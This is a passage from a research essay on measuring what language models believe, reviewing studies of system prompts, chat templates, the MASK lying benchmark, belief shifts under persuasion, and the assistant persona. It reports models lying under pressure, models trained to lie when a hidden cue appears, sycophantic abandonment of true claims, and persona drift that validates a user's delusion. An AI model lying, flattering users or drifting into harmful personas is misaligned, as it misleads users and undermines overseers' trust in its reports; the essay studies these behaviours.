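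The subjective questions came from questionnaires on seven attitudes, including altruism, traditionalism and endorsement of racist beliefs. Again the control personas stayed near the baseline. But in 35 of the 49 combinations of model and attitude, the paraphrases differed from each other by more than chance would explain. The differences may be small, because Luz de Araujo and Roth asked each questionnaire item in 31 wordings, and a test on that much data can detect slight effects. In one case, GPT-3.5 rated a set of tweets as more racist under the control personas as a group than with no persona. Refusal rates also varied between paraphrases. The study measured accuracy on factual questions and average ratings on subjective ones, so the two results aren't directly comparable and don't establish that neutral prompts agree on facts but disagree on values.

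In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how system prompts change the activity inside 17 post-trained models. They gave the models 100 questions under 20 system prompts and with none. Four of the prompts were close to neutral, including an empty string and "You are a helpful assistant." They scored the similarity of each layer's activity with and without the prompt from 0 to 1, and counted a layer as altered if its average score fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, the near-neutral prompts altered 4.9 per cent of layers on average, compared with 50.3 per cent for persona prompts. Models with more altered layers also tended to change the wording of their replies more.

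This suggests that choosing between an empty and a generic prompt usually matters much less than choosing to assign a character. The comparison may be flawed, though. Six of the 17 models belong to the Qwen2.5 series, and Usama and Chang used the official templates. If they left the default system prompt in place for the run with no prompt, the baseline for those six already contained "You are a helpful assistant.", and adding that sentence as a test would have changed very little. They also didn't measure credences, and a small change in a few layers could still turn a close "yes" into a "no".

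The result for formatting instructions is less reassuring. Prompts that specified the structure of the output altered 44.5 per cent of layers, nearly as many as the personas did. Researchers who want a credence often add such an instruction, asking for one word or a number. The instruction contains no opinion about lakes, but these results give no reason to assume that it leaves the model's processing unchanged.

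### Removing the template

If the template is the problem, the researcher could delete it and send the question as plain text. Base models are normally used this way, but they continue a document rather than answer anyone. In an example from Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a base version of Llama 4 is given the start of a list of English fruit names with their French translations. The model supplies the missing translation for "cherry" and then continues the list alphabetically from dates to pears.

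When a post-trained model is run without its chat template, its weights still reflect training on conversations, but its input no longer looks like a conversation. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the harmony format.

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, removed the template to see what sixteen post-trained models write when almost nothing constrains them. They generated 16,000 texts from each model, starting from 36 short openings such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark. One of the sixteen models, gpt-oss-120b, labelled the topics, and the main patterns stayed the same when Gemini and Claude models relabelled a sample. The gpt-oss models wrote about programming 27.1 per cent of the time and mathematics 24.6 per cent. Llama models most often wrote literary text, and Qwen models produced many multiple-choice exam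 questions. In 6.8 per cent of cases, the output became a single phrase repeated, usually until the length limit.

Kwon and Zou also tested the template's effect directly by asking fourteen models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with and without the template. With the template, most replies compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. The request was the same in both cases, so the template alone narrowed the range of answers.

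Together AI's summary of the study, *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), goes too far in describing the result as a glimpse of what a model learned "before alignment and prompting take over". Removing the template doesn't undo post-training, and the output still contained traces of it. Phrases such as "feel free to" and "let me know" appeared in more than a quarter of the collapsed texts from the Qwen and gpt-oss models. The openings weren't neutral either, since those that resembled the first words of an article led to more text about medicine and biology.

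The subjects a model writes about unprompted also don't show what it believes. The gpt-oss models wrote about law less than 0.2 per cent of the time, but Kwon and Zou note that they aren't necessarily worse than the others on legal tests. The experiment measured which subjects come up, so it gives no reason to think that an answer about Lake Baikal given without the template would be closer to the model's own credence.

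### Choosing a documented default

"No system prompt" therefore can't define a standard way to elicit credences across models. Without one, the context still contains an identity line in one model, two dates in another and only a role label in a third, so a researcher can't give them all the same empty context by deleting text. She could still use the input that each developer documents as the default.

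Keeling and Street thought a temperature of 1 was less arbitrary than other settings because the model learned its weights at that temperature. The same argument favours the chat template, because developers train their models on it. The argument is weaker for the sentences that a template inserts, since a model may have seen many different system messages in training. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared six system-prompt settings and found that the default tended to give the best results at following instructions. This offers some practical support for the inserted sentences, but following instructions well is different from reporting a credence accurately.

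Using each developer's default also makes models harder to compare. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used the default template for every model except Llama, where it departed from the documented format by removing the date lines, so that the inputs would match and the comparison would be fairer. A researcher who wants to know how a model behaves when used as its developer intended would keep the dates, and one who wants to know whether two models disagree about the lake might remove them. Either should publish the full string, the template version and the reasoning setting with the result.

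The template version matters because a developer can edit the template without retraining the model. If Alibaba deleted the two sentences from the Qwen2.5 template and the measured credence about Lake Baikal fell from 0.73 to 0.70, someone who treats the default as a convention could report the template version with each figure. But someone who thinks the default reveals the model's own credence would have to explain how that credence changed without any change to the weights.

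## A fresh conversation as the baseline for what a model believes

When a model falsely tells a user that Lake Baikal holds less water than the five Great Lakes combined, a researcher has to know what the model believes to tell whether it is lying or mistaken. If she suspects sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, she has to know what the model would have answered if the user had expressed no opinion. And if she thinks a long conversation has changed the model's belief, she has to know what it believed beforehand. A common solution is to ask the question in a fresh conversation, or something close to one, although even a fresh conversation contains whatever the chat template adds.

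### Asking again without the pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces 1,500 test cases to separate lies from mistakes. Each case pairs a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent, with a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, such as a press statement that a false figure would help.

To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask about the proposition three times without the pressure. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions about related details. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions, and the system prompt is always "You are a helpful assistant." A further language model reads each reply and records which answer, if any, it commits to. If the pressured statement contradicts the belief, the case counts as a lie. If the model lacks the knowledge or its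 unpressured answers disagree with each other, the researchers record "no belief", and the case can't count as a lie. (In one of the six types of case, the system prompt itself supplies the facts, so they ask no belief questions.)

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Grok 2 in 63.0 per cent. Without pressure to misstate the propositions, GPT-4o got 78.6 per cent of them right, so ignorance can't explain most of its false statements.

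Under the "no belief" rule, a model without a consistent belief is not counted as lying, and this affects comparisons between models. The very small Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13.1 per cent of cases, half the rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it was also right on only 23.0 per cent of the propositions, and a model with few consistent beliefs has few opportunities to contradict them. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to lie more. This relationship weakened but remained when Ren and colleagues left out the cases with no belief.

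The rule also reduces a degree of belief to "yes", "no" or "no belief". Suppose a model answers "yes" to the question about Lake Baikal with probability 0.73, independently each time. Three direct questions would produce three yeses in 39 per cent of trials, three noes in 2 per cent, and a mixture in 59 per cent. The most likely record would be "no belief", even though the model usually answers yes. The rule would record a definite "yes" for a model that was only 60 per cent confident but always gave its best guess. The benchmark can identify contradictions between answers, but its reference belief isn't a credence.

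### Before and after a conversation

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, use the unpressured answer as the starting point for measuring change. If x is a question, y the model's answer and c the text that has accumulated in its context, they define a shift in stated belief as the move

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c),

where ∅ means that no context has accumulated. They ask the question, give the model a task that fills its context, and then ask again.

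In some trials, the model debated a model from another family, or that model tried to persuade it over ten rounds. These trials used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In other trials, the model answered 51 political survey questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words of political writing or doing its own research on the web. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed. The persuasion figures are for attempts that relied on giving information, one of five techniques.

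| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

A model that answered at random would change many answers whatever happened between the first and second time it was asked. GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent of its political answers after doing research, so its answers to those questions must be fairly steady. Its answers to the moral and safety questions may be less steady, since the researchers chose safety requests that one model accepted and another refused. Asking the moral and safety questions twice with nothing in between would show how often those answers change on their own.

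Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour, by giving the models tasks in which their choice of tool implied a position. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behaviour in 40.0 per cent of cases but its stated belief in only 24.9 per cent. GPT-5 changed its behaviour in 40.6 per cent of cases and its stated belief in 54.7 per cent. In longer conversations, stated beliefs changed early and then settled, while behaviour continued to change. The researchers note that neither measure necessarily matches an internal belief. Even with a fixed baseline context, then, how much a model appears to change depends on which measure a study uses.

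Many of these questions are contestable, so a change of mind might be reasonable. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, pressed models on claims they should have no reason to abandon, trying to get them to accept that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, using five fresh conversations for each model and claim.

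The models began by rejecting the falsehoods, often in strong terms. The researchers then appealed to friendship, argued that a system trained on text can't verify what it has learned, and used the model's earlier concessions against it. They offered no evidence about the claims themselves. Every model gave up at least one of the five true claims, and there was no claim that all of them kept. The older models typically gave way within three to eight turns. Some models, including Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner, accepted Barcelona as the capital after agreeing that they and the user were friends who should trust each other. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 resisted until later, when the researchers exploited their concessions and criticised the way they were arguing.

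Sokol and colleagues counted suspending judgement as "giving way", as well as endorsing the falsehood, and a single run out of five was enough. The study therefore shows that such conversations exist, but not how common they are. They also didn't put people through the same conversations, so nobody knows how well a person would have resisted.

These reversals are hard to see as changes of credence in response to evidence. One prompt pushes the model to accept a credence of 50 per cent. A model with a credence of 0.9999 that 2 + 2 = 4 has odds of 9,999 to 1, so to reach even odds it would need evidence 9,999 times as likely if the sum were wrong as if it were right. The sceptical argument is far weaker evidence than that, since it concerns how the model learned and would apply equally to any claim.

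The model may just have been going along with the user. Sokol and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring sincere agreement and excluding openly hypothetical replies, but they accept that a model could pretend without saying so. The before-and-after comparison gives the same result whether or not the model was pretending. If it was, its answer from the start of the conversation is the better guide to its belief. Otherwise, it gave up even arithmetic without relevant evidence, and its first answer was a belief that it held only until someone argued with it.

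### Showing the model its own answer

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the answer fixed and changes the context in which the model judges it. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash questions under system prompts that requested either a correct answer or a false one. In the same response, each model rated how likely its answer was to be correct, choosing from ten phrases ranging from "almost certainly incorrect" to "almost certainly correct". The researchers converted these phrases into numbers from 0.05 to 0.95.

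A model that has been told to answer falsely might rate its answer as false only because of the instruction. To check for this, Asad and colleagues showed the same model the question and its final answer in a new context, without the system prompt, any role instruction, the model's reasoning or its first rating, and asked it to rate the answer again.

On 100 two-option ethical dilemmas, the instruction made almost no difference to two of the models. Qwen and gpt-oss rated the falsehoods they had been asked to give at 0.050 to 0.070 on average with the instruction, and at 0.050 to 0.054 without it. On 334 items from MASK and 300 scenarios from DeceptionBench, a set of cases with conflicting motives, removing the instruction usually raised the ratings by 0.06 to 0.16, but they stayed at or below 0.27.

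Some answers were deceptive even though nobody had asked for a falsehood. Asad and colleagues had GPT-5 Nano read each model's reasoning and answer and flag attempts to mislead. In the new context, without the original system prompt, Qwen and GLM rated their own flagged answers as less likely to be true than their unflagged ones. The average ratings were between 0.16 and 0.56 for flagged answers and between 0.77 and 0.81 for unflagged ones.

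The new context still contains the model's answer, which may show signs of being false, and the scenario that created the pressure, which is part of the question. Removing the instruction can also change the ratings a great deal. GPT-5 Nano didn't flag some of the answers that Qwen gave under an instruction to be false, for instance because Qwen had refused or openly called the answer incorrect. The average rating for these answers was between 0.06 and 0.57 before the instruction was removed and between 0.47 and 0.94 after.

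The method of asking can matter even more than the context. Asad and colleagues also asked whether each answer was correct, "True or False", and computed the share of probability on the "true" tokens. For GLM's flagged answers on DeceptionBench, the chosen phrases averaged 0.555 in the fresh context and the token measure averaged 0.890. The researchers consider the token measure unreliable for GLM, which is reasonable because it barely distinguished flagged answers from unflagged ones. But they had to compare groups of answers to reach that judgement, because they could not tell from the fresh context alone which number was GLM's credence.

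### Whether the belief carries over

Calling a pressured statement a lie, as MASK does, assumes that the model still held its unpressured belief when it made the statement. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this assumption can be false, because a prompt may change what the model believes.

Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a system prompt telling it that it was Qwen. They found it very difficult to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen, and succeeded only with convincing evidence that it couldn't be, or with prompts that came close to jailbreaks, which are designed to get round a model's training. They think the system prompt changed Gemini's belief about what it was, so its answer was wrong but honest. If they are right, someone who compared that answer with Gemini's usual account of itself would mistakenly conclude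 that it was lying.

Smith and colleagues reject the obvious alternative explanation, that Gemini was obeying its system prompt as Google trains it to do over many turns, because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, and neither did prompts that assigned Gemini a more implausible or fictional character. Gemini also dropped its roles in MASK easily. When the researchers told it that it could stop roleplaying and asked it about itself, it almost always identified itself correctly.

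Gemini's response to the Qwen prompt is less strange than it sounds. The default prompt for Qwen2.5 models contains the same claim, which is true of those models. A model that has learned to treat such lines as accurate has some reason to believe one, especially if nothing else in the conversation bears on its identity. The experiment suggests that a system prompt can outweigh what a model learned about itself in training, but claims about identity may be unusually easy to change this way because, unlike the volume of Lake Baikal, they can depend on which company is running the model.

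Ren and colleagues tried to avoid changing the models' beliefs when they designed MASK. They excluded prompts claiming that new evidence supported the falsehood and, where possible, set cases in years covered by the models' training data. This deals with prompts that argue for the falsehood, but the Qwen prompt contains no argument, only a plausible statement about the situation.

They also have some direct evidence that beliefs carried over. After GPT-4o had responded to the pressure prompts, they asked a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of its role. In cases where the model had been clearly honest or dishonest, its report of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's label 83.6 per cent of the time. This supports most of the labels but isn't conclusive, because the follow-up question changes the context again, and a model that believed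 its statement at the time might later say it had lied.

MASK has a different problem when the belief does persist, because a false statement in an obvious fiction may not be a lie. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent who assures the president that some documents are secure, and its reply includes descriptions of its posture and expression. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini thought it was really speaking to the president. When they asked it to guess the job of a prompt's writer, it often suggested an AI safety researcher for MASK prompts, but rarely for system prompts from real applications.

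Training can also make a belief depend on context. Asad and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant cue, such as a female name. Without the cue, the models they kept were right at least 90 per cent of the time. With it, a Gemma model and a Qwen model gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.844 and 0.866. These models are lying if the baseline is their answer without the cue, but sincerely wrong if it is the rating they give alongside the false answer. Smith and colleagues had already suggested that such training might teach a model to treat the cue as changing which answer is right. Cooney responded to their concerns about models trained to lie by adding tests of whether a trained model's belief carries over to situations unlike those in its training.

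Smith and colleagues suggest that a researcher can often find out what a model believes in a particular context by questioning it there and checking that its answers agree when she rewords the questions. Under a prompt that favours the wrong answer about Lake Baikal, she might ask which body of water is larger, then ask for the two volumes, and check whether the answers are consistent. She then doesn't have to assume that the model's beliefs carry over from another conversation. But a model that is lying may keep all its answers consistent with the lie. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, she would then have to rely on what the model does in other contexts, and so would again have to assume that its beliefs persist from one context to another.

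### What the baseline has to be

Studies of belief change need only a fixed point of comparison. The credence about Lake Baikal was 0.73 after the plain question and 0.85 at the end of a friendly conversation, so the conversation raised it by 0.12, whether or not 0.73 is the model's own credence. If the researcher instead began with the fact-checker's prompt and the credence rose from 0.40 to 0.60, that comparison would be just as valid. She might learn more from doing both, since the size of the effect may depend on where she starts.

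Geng and colleagues conclude that accumulated context makes a model's opinions unreliable. The shifts support this, because users can't depend on advice that varies with the length of the conversation. But they don't show that the first answer was more truly the model's own. If someone changes her mind after reading 80,000 words of political philosophy, her new opinion is still her own, and the same could be true of a model.

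A fresh conversation may not be the best baseline for measuring sycophancy. The friendly conversation differs from the plain question in length, tone and subject, as well as in the user's enthusiasm for the lake. To isolate the effect of that enthusiasm, the researcher could run the same conversation with a user who shows no preference and compare the answers. This comparison would work even though neither context is neutral.

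A monitor could use belief ratings to detect deception even if they weren't real credences, as long as they correlated reliably with it. Asad and colleagues used low belief ratings from the original context to pick out Qwen's flagged answers under prompts that didn't request falsehoods. Given one flagged and one unflagged answer, the rating would rank them correctly about 88 per cent of the time on DeceptionBench and 86 per cent on MASK. The ratings are useful for this only if the flags are accurate, which is in some doubt because GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed on only 69.5 per cent of a sample of 600 responses. The method also failed for the Qwen model trained to respond to female names, whose belief ratings did no better than chance at separating false answers from correct ones.

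An accusation of lying depends on what the model believed when it made the statement. Neither a fixed point for comparison nor the model's own credence is enough to establish that. Suppose the plain question reveals the model's own credence that Lake Baikal holds more water, but a misleading system prompt then changes that credence. If the model tells the user that the lake holds less, it is mistaken, not lying. But if the plain question reveals only one perspective among many, and the model keeps that perspective under pressure, then it is lying when it tells the user that the lake holds less in order to mislead her. So even proof that a fresh conversation is the privileged context would not answer the persistence objection.

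A researcher may be unable to establish what a model believed when it answered under pressure, but can still report that the answer contradicted the one it gives without pressure. MASK measures this contradiction directly. The measurement is useful because a user who receives a false poverty figure is misled whether the model was lying or had come to believe the figure.

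## Treating the trained assistant's answer as the model's own

According to one proposal, a post-trained model's credence is whatever the assistant persona expresses by default, so the speaker matters more than the context. On this view, the 0.73 for Lake Baikal counts as the model's credence because the assistant gave it, and the fact-checker's 0.40 doesn't. A plain question in a fresh conversation is useful only because the assistant normally answers it.

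This proposal allows the assistant to change its mind, so the 0.85 at the end of the friendly conversation can also be its own credence. But the proposal needs a reason to prefer the assistant to the many other speakers a model can imitate. Pretraining doesn't provide one, since it treats the words of a novelist, a physicist and an angry forum user alike. Post-training singles out the assistant, because developers adjust the weights to improve its side of a dialogue and use the user's side only as input.

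### A character and its author

Whether the assistant can own a belief depends on how it relates to the network that produces its words. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build on earlier work by many others to propose that a network learns to simulate characters while it learns to predict text. In one of their examples, Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, the network has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as a reader does with Linda and David.

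On this account, an answer can change because the character has changed. Marks and colleagues discuss an experiment in which training a model to use archaic bird names also led it to state that the United States has 38 states. Their explanation is that the training made the network more confident that the Assistant lives in the nineteenth century, when the country had 38 states for some years. If so, a researcher who recorded a fall in the model's credence that there are 50 states would have misinterpreted the new answer, because the training gave the model no evidence about the number of states.

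Mistakes are similarly ambiguous. When a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the error or may not have known better. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the network was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who can add and one who answers no to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. The yes-or-no ratio at the start of that answer would probably have given a low credence in the sum, even though the model had just confirmed it.

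The Assistant also seems to be built from the same internal features, or patterns of activity, as the other characters. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers found features that are strongly active on training text in which people are sycophantic or secretive. Strengthening those features made the Assistant sycophantic or secretive too. Some features appear only after post-training, but in another study they were under 1 per cent of the total. Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may find reused features more easily than new ones. With that caveat, the evidence suggests that any privilege the Assistant has comes from how training uses it rather than from separate machinery.

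### What might lie behind the assistant

Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant explains the system's behaviour, and they describe several possibilities. Their main concern is whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. The last column of the table applies the same possibilities to credence.

| View | What produces the answer | Whose credence the researcher reads |
|---|---|---|
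| Operating system | A neutral simulator runs the Assistant | The Assistant's |
| Router | A simple mechanism chooses which character speaks | That of the character it chose |
| Actor | Another human-like character plays the Assistant | The Assistant's, if the actor plays it faithfully |
| Narrative | The network continues a story about the Assistant | The Assistant's at that point in the story |
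| Shoggoth | An alien agent uses the Assistant as a mask | Whatever the agent has the Assistant express |

The proposal works best on the operating-system view, because the simulator has no opinions that could conflict with the Assistant's. It fails on the shoggoth view, because the agent behind the Assistant could have any credence, whatever the Assistant answers.

The router view causes a less obvious problem. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it might switch to Bob, who would be telling the truth, whenever the Olympics come up. In that case, a researcher who saw every reply labeled "assistant" could easily conclude that the model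 had no credence about the Olympics, although Alice would have had one.

Some evidence counts against the shoggoth view, which holds that an agent with its own aims is behind the Assistant. If that were true, we might expect to see signs of the agent when the Assistant isn't speaking. But when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats as plain text, with no chat template, it continued with the formatting code of a programming notebook, as a base model might have done.

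They found an exception when they wrote a user's message in which a coin flip determined the model's task. Heads meant calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The text stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, some with the harmless task on tails, the model favoured the outcome that led to the task the Assistant prefers. The base model typically gave each outcome about 50 per cent.

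The missing word belonged to the user, so the Assistant's preferences were affecting text that it wasn't speaking. This suggests that post-training lets the Assistant influence the whole model. It is also a problem for measuring credences, because 0.88/(0.88 + 0.01) is about 0.99, which would be an absurd degree of belief that a fair coin had landed heads. Marks and colleagues think several of their views can explain the result. A shoggoth might share the Assistant's preferences, the network might predict that stories turn out as the Assistant prefers, or the Assistant's traits might carry over to every character the network simulates.

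Conversely, the Assistant may not be speaking even in a fresh conversation with the correct template. When a user sent only "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a computer program. Programmers use "{prompt}" as a placeholder, and the network apparently treated the conversation as part of a script.

### Locating the default speaker

If post-training selects one character from many, researchers might be able to tell from the network's internal activity whether that character is speaking. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in *The Assistant Axis* (2026).

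They first needed examples of default behaviour. They asked each model 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, and asked each question five times. One of the five runs had no system prompt. The other four had prompts that told the model to behave normally, for instance "Respond as yourself". They then put the same questions to the model in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five system prompts for each role. Another language model judged whether the replies really took on the role. For the default and for each role, the researchers averaged the network's activity over the tokens of the replies. The axis is the difference

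v = (average activity as the default assistant) − (average activity across the roles that the model fully adopted).

The further a reply's activity lies in the direction of v, the more the model is behaving like its default self.

As a check, Lu and colleagues computed the direction along which the roles differ most from each other, without using the default replies. In all three models, it ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as analysts and reviewers. The default assistant was near the analyst end, 3 per cent of the way in from the edge of the range. On the next nine directions it was much nearer the middle. So the default is recognisable from the model's internal states, although its extreme position may partly reflect the number of fanciful characters on the list.

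Four-fifths of the default sample came from prompts that asked the model to respond in its default way. Pooling those replies with the ones given without a system prompt is reasonable for finding a general manner of speaking. But a researcher measuring a credence would have to check that the model gives the same number when told "Respond as yourself" as it does with no instruction.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether models stay near the default over the course of a conversation. Other language models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, and the models under test had no system prompt. The models stayed close to the default when helping with coding or writing, but moved steadily away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or explored whether AI systems are conscious. Technical questions and practical requests kept them near the default, while emotional disclosures and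 demands that the model reflect on its own processes produced drift. The content of the user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but only weakly predicted how far the reply would move from the previous one (R² of 0.10).

A plain question about the volume of a lake should therefore be fairly safe. The risk is greater when a researcher suspects that the assistant's answer is only a performance and presses the model for what it really thinks. One of the user messages that caused drift accused the model of "still hedging, still performing". If pressing the model changes its answer, the new answer may come from a character that the researcher's questions created.

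Drift can change what a model asserts as well as its tone. In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was awakening. Qwen hedged at first, but later told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real". The researchers then replayed the user's messages while keeping the activity from falling too far from the default. At each chosen layer, they replaced the activity h with

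h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis and τ is the lowest value allowed. If v has length 1, the position is 3 and τ is 5, the formula adds 2v and brings the position up to 5. A position already above 5 stays where it is. With this cap in place, Qwen kept hedging.

Capping could provide a new canonical elicitation, in which the model is held at its default position and then asked the question. This would reduce the influence of earlier conversation without deleting it. But Hofweber and colleagues were reluctant even to restrict a model's output, because doing so changes the model, and capping changes it much more. Lu and colleagues tuned the cap to reduce harmful replies without harming performance on standard tests, and nobody has shown that it preserves credences. They conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant. They did not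 test frontier models, or any model while it was reasoning, so the assistants that most people use may hold their default position better.

### Predicting what Qwen believes

If the assistant is a character, the network might contain the information that a claim is true and still predict that the assistant will deny it. Suppose the network's information makes it 90 per cent likely that Lake Baikal holds more water than the Great Lakes, but only 60 per cent likely that Qwen thinks so. If the network is predicting Qwen, "yes" should get a probability of about 0.6. A researcher who read that as a credence about the lake would be mistaken, because it would be a credence about Qwen. If Qwen and the model have the same beliefs, she should be trying to measure the 0.9.

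*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) tests which description fits better. For each of several false claims, the researchers generated about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen believes the claim and that the claim is false, then trained Qwen3-32B on them. One set reported that Qwen wrongly denies that an enzyme complex needs lipoic acid. The documents contained no examples of Qwen answering questions. If the trained model predicts what Qwen would say, it should repeat the mistake when it speaks as Qwen, but if it simply is Qwen, it should answer correctly, because it has learned that the claim is false and Qwen is meant to be honest.

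The researchers asked 16 questions, four times each, under five conditions. Half the questions were about Qwen's errors and half were about the subject itself. A short system prompt told the model that it was Qwen3, another told it that it was Claude, a third asked it to role-play Qwen3, and a fourth described Qwen at length in the style of a commercial product. The fifth condition had no system prompt.

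Under all five conditions, the model learned that Qwen holds the false belief. It asserted the falsehood itself more often when a prompt mentioned Qwen, and most often when told to role-play. With the Claude prompt or no prompt, it mostly gave the right answer. The effect was much weaker for errors that could hurt someone, such as the claim that a toxic nickel compound forms only at high temperatures. The model also barely adopted a harmless claim about haemoglobin, and it repeated the myth that the Great Wall is visible from space as readily when told it was Claude as when the prompt mentioned Qwen. When the researchers put the documents in the conversation instead of training on them, the model accepted what they reported about Qwen but didn't repeat the error.

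The researchers had thought a much stronger effect plausible, and they call the result negative. In their view, Qwen3-32B behaves somewhat like a predictor but is mostly well described as just being Qwen. A further test supports this. They trained the model on events of 2025 and on the fact that Qwen's knowledge ends in October 2024. A pure predictor should have answered as if it lacked information about the events. But the trained model declined to answer only 5 or 6 per cent of the time under the two prompts that identified it as Qwen, and never without a system prompt.

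Even the modest effect may not come from prediction. A model that reads "You are Qwen3" may treat it as an instruction to act like the Qwen in the documents, which the researchers find very plausible. They suggest training the identity into the model and then testing it without a system prompt. A commenter suggested the opposite, that the network does predict Qwen but post-training has separately taught it to suppress false statements. The model would then appear to hold true beliefs even if it was actually a predictor.

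For canonical elicitation, the most important comparison is between the short Qwen prompt and no prompt. The short prompt is true and closely resembles the default that the Qwen2.5 template inserts. A researcher could defend either condition as a request for the assistant's own view. Yet for the false belief about lipoic acid, the choice between them affected how often the model answered correctly. The model had unusual training, so the gap should normally be smaller, but the experiment shows that "the assistant's default answer" can refer to two different answers.

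With the short Qwen prompt, the model said in one reply that Qwen models are wrong to deny the role of lipoic acid, and in reply to another question it denied that role. The researchers selected these examples for their high scores. A person who said both things would be calling her own opinion a mistake. The two replies make more sense together if, in the second, the model is performing the error that the first describes.

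### What training adds, and what it can hide

The best argument for treating the assistant's answer as the model's own is that developers train the assistant to be truthful. Hofweber and colleagues thought a state had to be held to a standard of truth to count as a belief. Post-training applies that standard to what the assistant says, but not to what the model says when it plays a pirate or a conspiracy theorist on request. The assistant's 0.73 therefore has a connection to belief that the fact-checker's 0.40 lacks, even if the developer wrote the fact-checker's instructions with accuracy in mind.

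Users also talk to the assistant, so its credence is worth knowing whether or not it counts as the model's own. The assistant's stability is a weaker reason to treat its answer as the model's. The default persona is stable in ordinary work, but Lu and colleagues' three models gave harmful replies to between 65 and 89 per cent of requests when a prompt was designed to change their persona, compared with under 5 per cent without one.

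The default answer is a product of a company's choices, but this alone is little reason to deny that it is the model's own. Parents and teachers influence what people believe, and those beliefs are still their own. There is more reason to deny it when a company trains what the assistant says without changing what it believes. Marks and colleagues give the example of training an assistant to deny that it deserves moral consideration. This might lead the network to represent the Assistant as a character who believes it does deserve consideration but hides that belief. The denial would then be a stable default answer, familiar to users, but insincere.

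One way to look for such a gap is to ask in a format that post-training didn't cover. *On the functional self of LLMs* (2025), a proposal for a research programme, reports that models' answers about their goals and values change in such a format. It treats this as a hint that a model may have a "functional self", a lasting set of values and outlooks that differs from the assistant's. The proposal also considers that the model may have fully adopted the assistant as its self, or may have no self and only a collection of personas, with the assistant as the default. A commenter objected that these are false alternatives, because a model's character comes from pre-training, post-training and prompts together.

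If a change of format changes the answer, the format may have bypassed the assistant's training and reached something more lasting, or it may have made the model fall back on predicting ordinary text, as Claude did with the request for a poem. In the second case, the new answer would have less claim to be the model's own than the assistant's answer has. To show that the model has a self distinct from the assistant, a researcher would need to find the same unexpected answer in many unfamiliar formats. It would also help if that answer predicted the model's choices better than the assistant's answer does.

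### An underspecified character

The assistant also may not have an opinion to report on every subject. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that developers left the assistant character badly underspecified. They asked models to predict the words of a helpful, honest and harmless AI before any such AI existed, so the training text couldn't show what one was like. Later models could fill the gaps partly from what people had written about earlier ones.

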